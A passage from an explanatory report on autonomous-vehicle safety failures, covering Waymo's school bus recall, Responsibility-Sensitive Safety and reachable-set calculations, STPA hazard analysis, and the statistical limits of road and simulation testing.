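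The school bus's extended stop arm was strong evidence against the prediction in the second step, because the driver retracts it before leaving. But the software had come to treat the car's own position as part of the reason the bus wasn't moving.

Waymo's remedy changed the fourth step. With the new software, the car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This was a sensible place to intervene, because the car stays stopped even if its prediction is wrong. A better prediction was not strictly necessary, because the law required the car to wait whatever the bus driver intended.

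The four questions have clearer answers in this case than in any other. Every state's law describes the situation, and children learn to cross in front of the bus. The software could represent the situation, since it had already made the car stop. The lights and stop arm were detectable, and staying stopped would usually have delayed the car by less than a minute. The car might have had to move a little to let an ambulance past, but it would not have had to drive past the bus.

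### Did the fix hold?

Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected driving systems between November 5 and 17, 2025, before it filed the recall on December 10. Violations continued after the fix, and the Austin school district told CBS News that it had recorded its 20th of the school year by December 1. The district also said that Waymo had refused to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

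The fault described in the recall report probably did not cause all the school bus violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14. But the Austin district had documented 19 incidents by November 24, according to an NHTSA official's email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and Atlanta's schools knew of six by early December. Some of these incidents may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but the gap between incidents and citations is large enough to suggest other causes as well.

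One later violation clearly had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No." The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

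In Cruise's dragging case, waiting for remote staff would probably have protected the woman under the car. In Austin, the car did wait, but the remote agent gave the wrong answer. Remote agents see the street through cameras and may be answering quickly, so a single "No" is a weak reason to pass a vehicle that the car has already stopped for because it might be a school bus. The car could have requested a second agent's opinion or stayed until the bus moved.

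Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB had opened an investigation in January but had not determined a probable cause in its preliminary account.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. The remedy may have corrected the ranking of the two rules without ending the violations.

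Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters would still cause a violation every few weeks.

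## Would worst-case assumptions about road users have prevented these crashes?

A car can work out everywhere a pedestrian could go, given some limit on how fast people move, and drive so that it can avoid all of those places in time. It then doesn't have to predict where the pedestrian will go. The same approach would probably have prevented the collision with the towed pickup in Phoenix. It would have been less reliable in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software had lost some of the information this approach needs.

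### A following distance that allows for hard braking

The best-known system of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that driving would be impossible if a car had to allow for the most extreme behavior of everyone around it. RSS therefore assumes the worst case only within stated limits.

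For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterward.
- b_max is the hardest braking it assumes of the front car.

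The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 25.6 − 14.1 = 19.3 meters. It depends heavily on what the car assumes about the driver ahead:

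| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| 10 m/s² | 22 m |
| It stops instantly | 33 m |

A shorter following distance lets traffic flow better but leaves more situations in which a car cannot stop in time. If the car in front hits a stopped truck and halts almost on the spot, a car following 19.3 meters behind will hit it at about 13 mph, even if the following car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second.

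When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder, after its response time, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car stays within its limits. The rule would have suited the situation in which Cruise's car hit the articulated bus, because it needs only the position and speed of the bus's visible rear section.

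RSS also assigns responsibility. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light too late for a car to stop, the car may hit them, but under RSS it is not responsible. Proving that a car never causes a crash therefore doesn't prove that it will never be in one.

### Everywhere a road user could be

A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time. For a pedestrian who can move at up to 1.8 meters per second in any direction, it is a circle with a radius of 1.8 meters after one second and 3.6 meters after two. The car is safe if its path avoids the set at every moment.

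For vehicles, the sets grow faster. A car traveling at 15 meters per second might be able to accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 3 m/s². After two seconds, it could be anywhere from 14 to 34 meters ahead and up to 6 meters to either side. That covers more than one neighboring lane on each side, so a planner that avoided the whole set could hardly drive alongside other vehicles.

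Designers therefore shrink the set, for example by assuming that drivers stay in their lanes or obey other traffic rules. *SanDRA* (2025), a method that uses reachable sets to check a language model's driving decisions, guarantees that the car won't collide if others act in line with "the assumed traffic rules and modeling assumptions." The guarantee may not cover a pedestrian who crosses illegally.

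Computing the sets also takes time. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) needed 0.457 seconds to compute a full set for a simulated small-scale vehicle whose response to steering and acceleration was not exactly known. A car going 15 meters per second travels almost 7 meters in that time, though software built for a production car could be faster.

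Das and Ornik's faster method computes only how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as toward the car, and takes 0.154 seconds. It is quicker than the full computation only when no more than two directions are needed. In the directions they report, its estimate was up to 4.8 percent lower than the full computation's. The full computation itself overestimates how far the vehicle could move, so the true shortfall may be smaller, but a planner relying on the faster method would need a margin to cover it.

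### What IEEE 2846 requires designers to assume

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, identifies the assumptions that a safety model of this kind must consider. IEEE's pre-publication overview (2022) defines behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." The overview lists the quantities that need a limit in each of seven traffic scenarios. When a pedestrian crosses the car's path, for example, these include the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they can change direction, and their response time.

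The values for these assumptions are harder to settle. In a literature review for the standard, one source on jaywalkers at intersections gives an average speed of 1.8 meters per second and a maximum of 4.6. Another entry gives a maximum of 12.4 meters per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), covers how to choose and validate such values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits from traffic data for four scenarios, but leaves intersections and hidden road users to later work.

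According to the IEEE working group's page, the standard also does not cover errors in prediction or perception, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, keeps both restrictions.

### The price of a person at the curb

Suppose a person is standing at the curb, and the designers assume that this person could be in the car's lane at any moment. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². To be able to stop in time, its speed *v* must satisfy 0.5 · *v* + *v*² / 14 ≤ the distance to the person:

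| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 39 mph |
| 15 m | 26 mph |
| 5 m | 12 mph |
| 2 m | 6 mph |

The limit at 30 meters would rarely matter in a city, but the car would have to slow to a crawl as it drew level with the person. On a street with someone at the curb every few meters, it would never get back up to speed. At 6 mph, one kilometer takes about six minutes, compared with 75 seconds at 30 mph.

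The designers can allow a higher speed by assuming that the person needs time to reach the car's path. If that time is *T*, the car is safe when it can either stop short of the person or get its front past them within *T*. Its speed must then be no more than 14 · (*T* − 0.5) meters per second. For a person 2 meters from the car's path, the result depends on the assumed movement:

| Assumption | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed when passing |
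|---|---|---|
| The person runs at 4.6 m/s | 0.4 s | No speed is safe |
| The person walks at 1.8 m/s | 1.1 s | 19 mph |
| The person starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² | 1.4 s | 29 mph |
| The person stays on the sidewalk | Never | The speed limit |

The car can go faster in each row because the designers exclude some behavior. Suppose they use the assumption in the third row, and the person runs out at 3 meters per second when a car going 29 mph is 12 meters away. The person is in its path after 0.7 seconds, and the car hits them at about 21 mph. The software computed everything correctly, but the designers' assumption didn't cover what the person did.

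On some roads, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not make worst-case assumptions about pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that where there is a sidewalk, drivers may not need to worry that someone on it will suddenly run into the road. They also let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't jump out. Under that assumption, RSS could have permitted the Waymo car to pass the waiting vehicles in Santa Monica at 17 mph. However, RSS allows stricter limits for particular places, so a designer could have set one for streets around schools.

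### Caution can also cause false alarms

A wide limit makes trips slower if the car slows down in advance, and it can cause needless hard braking if the car responds only when a threshold is crossed. Suppose the following car from the first example is 20 meters behind the front car, slightly more than the required 19.3. If the front driver gently slows from 15 to 14 meters per second, the safe distance rises to 21 meters and the rule requires the following car to brake at 5 m/s². According to IEEE's overview, the UN rules for automated lane keeping classify any braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.

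Designers could choose gentler braking of 3 m/s², but that would raise the safe distance at 15 m/s to 36 meters, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. A planner can also keep a margin and start slowing before it reaches the threshold. Waiting to confirm the danger, as Uber did with action suppression, reduces false alarms too, but it uses up time the car may need. Hard braking isn't a safe default either, since motorcyclists ran into Zoox's vehicles when they braked hard.

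*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, treats RSS distances as intentionally conservative. These distances would flag many near-crashes as unsafe even though the cars could still physically avoid each other. In the example, if both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car doesn't accelerate first, it needs only 7.5 meters to avoid a collision, while RSS requires 19.3. ScenePilot therefore uses a less strict, physics-based version to find scenes that are difficult but solvable.

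### Tempe: the right rule with missing input

Under RSS, a car must brake for a pedestrian who has entered the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian has no right of way. Herzberg was already in the road when the car was more than 100 meters away, so this rule covered her. The pedestrian scenario in IEEE's overview fits her crossing less well, because it describes people "in or near the crosswalk zone" or entering a crosswalk. The overview says its scenarios are not exhaustive, but a designer who treated them as a checklist could still have missed the midblock crossing.

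The assumption about the pedestrian's movement would have held. She was walking at about 1.8 meters per second, the average for jaywalkers in IEEE's literature review.

However, the software could not provide what RSS required. With a half-second response time and the 2018 braking limits, the car needed about 51 meters to stop, so it had to recognize the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact. According to the reconstruction of Herzberg's walk, she was then about 1.7 meters from the car's lane.

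RSS estimates how far a pedestrian may travel before stopping. For someone who accelerates at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, the distance is 3.1 meters if they start at a walking speed of 1.8 m/s, but only 0.5 meters if they start from a standstill. With the correct speed, the rule would have required the car to brake 2.6 seconds before impact. But the software had just reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in place. If RSS had treated her as standing still, it would have allowed the car to continue until she was half a meter from its lane, about 2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop under the 2018 limits.

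The lost tracking history would have affected a reachable set less, because the set can be computed from a position and a maximum speed. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 7 meters from the car's lane. At 1.8 meters per second, she could have reached the lane in 3.9 seconds, well before the car arrived. The car could therefore have detected the conflict without data on which way she was walking.

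But Uber's software classed her as "other" much of the time and treated such objects as static. To protect her, the designers would have had to assume that an unidentified object might move like a pedestrian. By the calculation for the curb, the car would then have to slow to less than 2 mph for a traffic cone 1 meter from its path. The designers could exempt objects that had stayed still for several seconds, but the software would need a reliable tracking history to identify them.

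### San Francisco: a person who no longer moves like one

RSS compares the car with each other road user separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it this way to keep the computation manageable and prevent contradictory instructions to the car. As a result, RSS would not have compared the Nissan's path with the pedestrian's, an omission Exponent also found in Cruise's software. None of the seven scenarios in IEEE's overview describes a collision between two other road users.

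A worst-case assumption might still have made the car slow down because the woman was stranded in the next lane. Suppose she was standing 1 meter from the Cruise car's path and could start back toward the sidewalk at 2 m/s². She would reach its path in one second, so the formula for the curb allows a speed of 16 mph. That limit would have kept the car near the 15 mph it was doing when she stopped, which was probably slow enough to avoid her.

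The RSS paper's own pedestrian rule is looser because it assumes the pedestrian will also react to the danger and stop. With the paper's example values, a car may pass a standing pedestrian at any speed if it leaves half a meter of room. According to Koopman, the woman was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, but Cruise blacked out the direction. If she was moving toward the Cruise car's lane, the same rule would have required 2 meters.

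After the Nissan hit her, ordinary assumptions about pedestrians no longer held. She could not stop herself, and she briefly moved at roughly the Nissan's speed of 21.7 mph (9.7 meters per second). The sprinter's limit of 12.4 meters per second would have covered that speed, but applying it to everyone would have kept the car from passing people at the curb. A separate assumption for people who have just been hit would have avoided that problem, but only if the software could detect the impact.

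The car's perception software also stopped tracking her 2 seconds before contact, more than a second before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. A rule that checks the distance to each tracked person would not have covered her once tracking stopped.

The second phase is simpler in principle because the relevant RSS rule doesn't depend on how a trapped person moves. A stopped car must not start driving if its distance to the object ahead is unsafe, and a person under the car is closer than any safe distance. But Cruise's software was not tracking the trapped woman, so it had no distance to check.

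Reachable sets can avoid this problem if the software keeps updating the set after the sensors lose the person. The software last classified the woman correctly about 2.1 seconds before the car moved off again. At 1.8 meters per second, she could have been anywhere within 3.8 meters of her last position, including under the car. The sensors could rule out the parts of this area they could observe, but not the space under the car. A car that had to avoid the remaining area would have remained stopped. Koopman's stricter rule for moving after a collision gives much the same result.

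### Phoenix: one worst case works and another fails

The towed pickup was partly in the Waymo car's lane. Under RSS, a car has to keep a safe following distance from any vehicle that overlaps its path, whether or not that vehicle seems about to leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply their definitions to every point of a vehicle, which covers awkward shapes such as semi-trailers and cars with an open door. The rule would therefore have made the Waymo car slow down behind the pickup, provided the software measured the pickup's position correctly, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests a measurement error.

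A reachable set could have failed here. Many are based on a "bicycle" model, which Das and Ornik also use. It assumes that a vehicle travels in the direction it points and changes direction by steering. For the earlier example of a pickup towed along the lane at 12 meters per second while pointing 15 degrees away from it, the model predicts 1.6 meters of sideways movement in half a second. If the pickup's sideways acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², steering can change that by at most 0.4 meters. The set therefore extends from 1.2 to 1.9 meters to the side and excludes the real pickup, which hasn't moved sideways.

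The pickup is outside a set that was supposed to include every position it could reach. Allowing for sharper steering would not correct the model's mistake about direction. A cruder set, based on the measured velocity and a limit on acceleration in any direction, would include the pickup.

### Recent versions of the rules

Several recent projects try to loosen the limits by learning from road users' behavior. *SafeCast* (2025), a forecasting model, estimates RSS quantities such as maximum acceleration and braking from recorded movements, and uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates a road user's likely control actions from its observed motion and predicts the space it may occupy. Both approaches can let the autonomous vehicle drive faster, but a driver who has braked gently for a minute may still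 brake hard in the next second.

The same problem affects sets learned from pedestrian data. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) includes a separate category for illegal crossing, which would have been useful in Tempe. The paper measures how often a pedestrian's true future position falls inside the predicted set. Even if that happened 99 percent of the time, the predictions could still be wrong often for pedestrians who did something unexpected.

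Other researchers use RSS to judge how a car should have behaved. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates a dangerous maneuver by one vehicle, then replaces the other vehicle's response with that of a reference model. In the main version, the other vehicle follows its recorded path but brakes as the reference model would. RSS is one of three reference models. The main one brakes more gradually, which the paper describes as closer to how drivers behave.

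Investigators could apply this method to real crashes by keeping the movements of the Nissan and the pedestrian fixed and giving the Cruise car different rules. They would have to run it twice, once with the true positions and once with what the car's software registered. In Tempe, RSS would probably have prevented the crash only in the run with the true positions.

### Is a written assumption better than a learned one?

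One argument for explicit limits is that engineers can check them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify that RSS prevents collisions along a lane, then derived code from the verified model for testing in simulation. An engineer can compare an assumed maximum pedestrian speed of 1.8 meters per second with recordings and quickly find people who exceed it. A neural network may contain a similar assumption, but engineers cannot look up its value.

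Written limits also let the public decide how much risk to accept, and companies that use the same limits can be held to the same standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, and IEEE's overview cites a German rule that lets an automated car assume the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The opposing argument is that the list of assumptions is itself a behavior model, with the same kinds of gap. It can omit a behavior, as RSS omits collisions between two other road users, set a limit too low, or describe the wrong kind of motion. A proof may make the gap harder to notice, since people may take "proven safe" to mean safe in every situation.

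This objection is correct, but it is a stronger argument against relying on the list alone than against having one. A reviewer who reads that the car considers each road user separately can ask what happens when two of them collide, but would have trouble finding that omission in a trained network. It is less certain that anyone would have asked this question before October 2023.

The more serious weakness is that the rules depend on correct input. For these crashes, the most useful assumptions to add would have been about the car's own perception: that an object's class may be wrong, that a moving object keeps moving when its class changes, and that a person who disappears from view next to the car is still there. IEEE 2846 leaves perception errors out of its scope, so a designer could follow it fully without writing down any of these assumptions.

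## Would hazard analysis or testing have found the gaps first?

Before a crash, a company can look for gaps through hazard analysis, in which people reason through how a system could cause harm, or through testing. Hazard analysis would probably have exposed the danger of driving off after a collision, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco. Fairly simple tests would probably have exposed the tracking problem in Uber's software. Neither method was likely to reveal the exact sequence of events that threw a pedestrian in front of Cruise's car.

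### What Uber had in place

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. According to the NTSB, the head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties, without experience in safety management. The division had a list of core values but no formal safety plan that set out who should assess which risks.

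Uber also had rules for its operators, including a ban on phone use, but enforced them unevenly. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. During the same period, it cut each car's crew from two operators to one. A safety manager comparing these facts would have had good reason to object to the cut.

Nobody outside the company required more. Arizona did not require developers testing with an operator on board to apply for a permit or submit a safety plan. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 safety topics, but self-assessments were voluntary, and the agency published no evaluations of those it received. An official test would also have been hard to design. Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, acknowledged in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, that a standard "vision test" for automated driving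 would be difficult to develop.

### What "anticipated" means

The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations. The agency's analysis supports reading this to mean that Uber had reason to expect pedestrians to cross midblock, not that it had identified the classification problem and ignored it. The NTSB wrote that midblock crossing "should be an anticipated safety risk" in cities, and noted that Uber's operators encountered jaywalkers and trained for them. It did not claim that an engineer had warned about pedestrians losing their tracking history.

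The agency did not expect Uber to have found every flaw either. A company can ask what would happen if its software misjudged a pedestrian, even if it can't list all the ways that might happen.

Suppose the software misjudges one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, the operator misses one in 10 of those, and automatic emergency braking fails in one in five of the remaining cases. If these failures are independent, the car hits one pedestrian in 50,000. Without the emergency braking, it hits one in 10,000. Uber could have worked this out, at least roughly, without knowing why its software would fail.

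After the crash, Uber set up a safety department that was independent of its development and testing teams. It also began to build a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected this to take four to five years.

### How STPA works

Stanton (2019) writes in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* that older methods of hazard analysis tend to search for faulty components and emphasize human error. A fault tree, for example, starts with an accident and works backward through the failures that could produce it. These methods are poorly suited to finding gaps in behavior models, because a car can misjudge a pedestrian even when none of its parts is broken.

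System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead examines how a system is controlled. According to Leveson (2013) in *What is STPA?*, it shares the goal of other hazard analyses, which is to identify scenarios that lead to losses so that designers can eliminate or control them. But it is based on a different theory of how accidents happen. In slides on the method, Thomas (2018) describes a controller that sends commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and holds beliefs about the process's state. If those beliefs are wrong, the controller can cause an accident while working exactly as designed.

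Thomas cites a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed in Warsaw in September 1993. Its software treated a load of 6.3 tons on the wheels as evidence that the plane had landed. On the wet runway, the software blocked the wheel brakes for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9 seconds, by which time the plane was 1,525 meters down a 2,800-meter runway. Two people died. Airbus later reduced the threshold to 2 tons.

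An STPA has five main steps, although some versions combine the first two:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as death or injury.
2. Identify the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive.
4. For each command, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
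5. For each of these unsafe control actions, work out causal scenarios, which explain why the controller might behave that way.

### One command: move after a collision

The losses in this example are injuries to the person the car has hit and to other people on the road. The two main hazards are that the car moves while someone is under it or touching it, and that it stays where other traffic is likely to hit it.

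In Cruise's control structure, the collision detection software determined whether the car would pull over or stay where it was. The sensors and map provided feedback. Remote staff could advise the car, but the car could act without waiting for them.

The fourth step produces a short table:

| Command to move | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
| The software gives it | A person is under the car or touching it |
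| The software withholds it | The car is on a railroad crossing and a train is coming |
| The software gives it too early | Nobody has yet checked where the injured person is |
| The software continues it too long | The car is already dragging something |

For the first row, the analysts then ask why the software might classify the way as clear. The sensors might be unable to detect the person, the tracker might have lost them, or the software might have recorded the impact on the wrong side of the car. For the last row, they ask what feedback would show that the car was dragging someone, and what else the software might attribute that feedback to. In San Francisco, the software attributed the uneven wheel speeds to a faulty sensor.

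The analysts can also check each input separately. Cruise's software had two groups of objects and four sides for an impact, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, they can ask what the car would do if the object group or the side were wrong. If the software mistakes a side impact with a pedestrian for a frontal one, the car stays put and blocks a lane, but with the reverse error it may drive over someone. Because the reverse error is so much worse, the software should require much stronger evidence before it moves the car.

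The resulting safety constraint, much like Koopman's stricter rule, is that the car must not move after a collision with a person or an unidentified object until it or a human has established that moving would not endanger anyone.

### Would analysts have thought of it beforehand?

Hindsight has probably made this analysis tidier than one done before the crash would have been. But the most important row of the table does not depend on knowing what happened in San Francisco, because anyone who asks when it would be dangerous to move a car that has just hit a pedestrian is likely to think that the pedestrian could be underneath it.

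The causal scenario is harder to foresee. To predict that the software would record a frontal impact as a side impact, the analysts would have needed to know how the software located impacts and what the lidar could detect near the bumper. But they could have written the safety constraint without discovering this error, because the constraint applies whenever the person's location is unknown, whatever the cause.

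The method would have led less directly to the gap in Tempe. The relevant command is to brake for an object, and withholding it is unsafe if a pedestrian is about to enter the lane. The analysts would then have had to ask what the path prediction depended on, and what would happen if the object's class was wrong or kept changing. A safety specialist working only from a block diagram might never have asked this, but an engineer who knew the tracking software could have answered that the object's tracking history would be lost.

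A hazard analysis of the crash in which the Nissan threw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane would examine the command "accelerate past a person standing in the next lane." That command is unsafe if the person comes back into the car's lane. The analysts would probably have imagined the person turning around, not being hit by another car, but either possibility would have justified a lower speed.

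STPA can also reveal conflicts between rules. At school buses, Waymo's cars applied one rule to stay stopped and another to get out of the way. An analyst listing everything that could trigger the command to drive on would have seen the two rules together. Waymo would have had to repeat the analysis when it changed its intention predictions in August 2025.

The main practical objection to such an analysis is that it can produce hundreds of scenarios with no estimate of how likely each one is. Engineers have to decide which ones deserve attention, and they may dismiss an important one as far-fetched. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" when discussing tracking the pedestrian through the impact in San Francisco. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A team can at least require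 a written reason for each scenario it dismisses, so that others can challenge the decision.

### Published analyses came mostly after the crashes

In March 2019, a year after the Tempe crash, Stanton compared eight methods by applying them to it. The RAC Foundation, a British transport research organization, had commissioned the comparison to help choose a method for investigating road crashes. One of the eight, STAMP–CAST, uses the same theory as STPA but works backward from an accident. The comparison appeared eight months before the NTSB's final report, so it could not use that report's account of how the software handled a change in an object's class.

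Koopman's 2024 paper on the Cruise crash was also written after the event. It is a safety-engineering analysis, not an STPA. Koopman cites ISO 21448 to argue that developers must deal with functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

*STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems* (Ejaz and Chikonde, 2022), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied STPA to automated vehicles the year before the San Francisco crash. This is evidence that Cruise could have used the method, but not that an outsider could have found the error in its software.

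Cruise may have analyzed the pullover maneuver. Companies seldom publish their hazard analyses, and Koopman notes that both investigations Cruise commissioned excluded safety engineering practices. So it is unclear whether the company never considered a trapped pedestrian, considered that scenario and rejected it, or designed a safeguard that failed.

### What half a million miles can show

Road testing exposes the software to behavior that no analyst has listed, but testers must drive an enormous distance to learn much about rare events. If an event happens at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without it is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

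The NTSB reported that Uber's test cars had traveled the 11.2-mile route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles. Even if the software drove all those miles, a record with no pedestrian deaths could rule out only a death rate above one per 187,000 miles. In 2016, drivers in the United States killed about one pedestrian per 530 million miles. Uber's cars could have killed pedestrians at nearly 3,000 times that rate without this record ruling it out.

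Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out such rates takes far longer:

| Miles without the event | Rates ruled out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 560,000 (Uber's route in Tempe) | More than one per 187,000 miles |
| 5 million (about Cruise's driverless total) | More than one per 1.7 million miles |
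| 30 million | More than one per 10 million miles |
| 300 million | More than one per 100 million miles |

Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. If each had driven 150 miles a day, the fleet would have taken almost 14 years to drive 30 million miles and 137 years to drive 300 million.

The rule also holds only if the software and the traffic stay the same. A new release can introduce a fault, as one did ten weeks before Cruise's car hit the articulated bus, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. And 50,000 trips around one loop reveal little about other roads. The NTSB told the US Department of Transportation that "on-road testing by manufacturers of new technology cannot serve to demonstrate safety."

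That is right if demonstrating safety means showing that serious crashes are rare enough. Road testing can still find gaps, because the software makes many wrong predictions that don't lead to a crash.

### Counting predictions instead of crashes

According to the NTSB, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit a bent post in one incident and a parked car in another, and the remaining two were vandalism. Someone relying on this list would have worried about rear-end collisions rather than pedestrians.

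Uber's operators could also use a tablet to report unusual behavior by the software. But suppose the software predicted that someone crossing far ahead would stand still, and they finished crossing before the car arrived. The car would have driven normally, so the operator would have had nothing to report.

The recorded data would still have contained the error. Engineers could have searched it for every object that the software expected to stay in place but that moved more than a meter in the next second. The software changed its classification of Herzberg at least seven times in a few seconds, and if that was at all typical for people pushing bicycles, this search would have found similar cases. It would also have found many trivial ones, such as parked cars pulling out, so engineers would have had to sort the results by how close each object came to the autonomous vehicle's path.

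Uber could also have tested the software on this behavior deliberately, using the motorized dummies from its operator training. If the software mispredicted 10 percent of people who pushed a bicycle across the road at night, 30 trials with a dummy would have had a 96 percent chance of producing at least one error. The rule of three applies to trials as well as miles, so 300 trials without an error would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate under those conditions was below 1 percent.

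Someone has to choose the behavior for tests like these, but midblock crossing was an obvious choice. Adding a bicycle and darkness was less obvious, though not far-fetched. The trials would have cost very little compared with running 40 cars and employing 254 operators in Tempe.

Regression testing, which repeats old tests on each new software version, would have suited the school bus fault. Waymo's cars had thousands of school bus encounters a week, so the company had plenty of scenes to replay before the August 2025 release. A replay would have revealed the fault only if it ran long enough for the software to classify the car as in the way.

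After the San Francisco crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its historical driving data and running extensive simulations to find out whether the pullover error could recur. It could have done the same work before the crash, but it would have had to know what to look for.

### Searching for rare events in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than real traffic does. Some methods start with a recorded scene and change one road user's movements until the automated car has trouble. ScenePilot, for instance, looks for difficult scenes that the car could physically survive. Other methods train a neural network on recorded traffic and let it control all the simulated road users, who react to the car and to each other.

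Suppose a crash requires three unlikely events in a row: a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian, the car carries the pedestrian for a second or more, and the pedestrian falls into the next lane. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the sequence has a one in a million chance. An ordinary simulation would need about 3 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once.

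Engineers can instead use importance sampling, making each event happen half the time in simulation. The sequence then occurs in one run in eight, so 23 runs give the same 95 percent chance. To recover the true probability, they multiply each occurrence by the ratio of the sequence's real probability to its simulated one, which is (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008. Multiplying this by 1/8 gives one in a million again.

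The estimate depends on the probabilities that go into it. If each event really has a probability of 1 in 50, the sequence is eight times as likely as the engineers think. More importantly, someone has to include the events. A simulator can produce only the behavior its model allows. If simulated pedestrians pass through other cars, or if the run ends as soon as two other road users touch, no number of runs will show a pedestrian being thrown into the next lane.

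A traffic model trained on recordings has a similar problem, since the recordings contain few collisions and the model may learn never to produce them. If a company uses similar models to predict traffic and to simulate it, both may lack the same behavior, and the car will pass the test because the simulation never produces that behavior.

Many simulations also skip perception and give the planner a correct list of the objects around the car. A simulation of the Tempe crash done this way would have labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian, kept her tracking history and probably shown the car stopping. Engineers would have had to run recorded or realistic artificial sensor data through the whole system to reproduce the error. The same is true of the dragging in San Francisco, where the lidar could not detect most of the woman in front of the bumper.

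Collecting more data improves both the models being tested and the models used to test them, but their handling of rare behavior improves slowly. Even ten times as much driving as Baniodeh and colleagues used would contain, on average, only four or five examples of an event that happens once in a million hours, which may still be too few to learn from.

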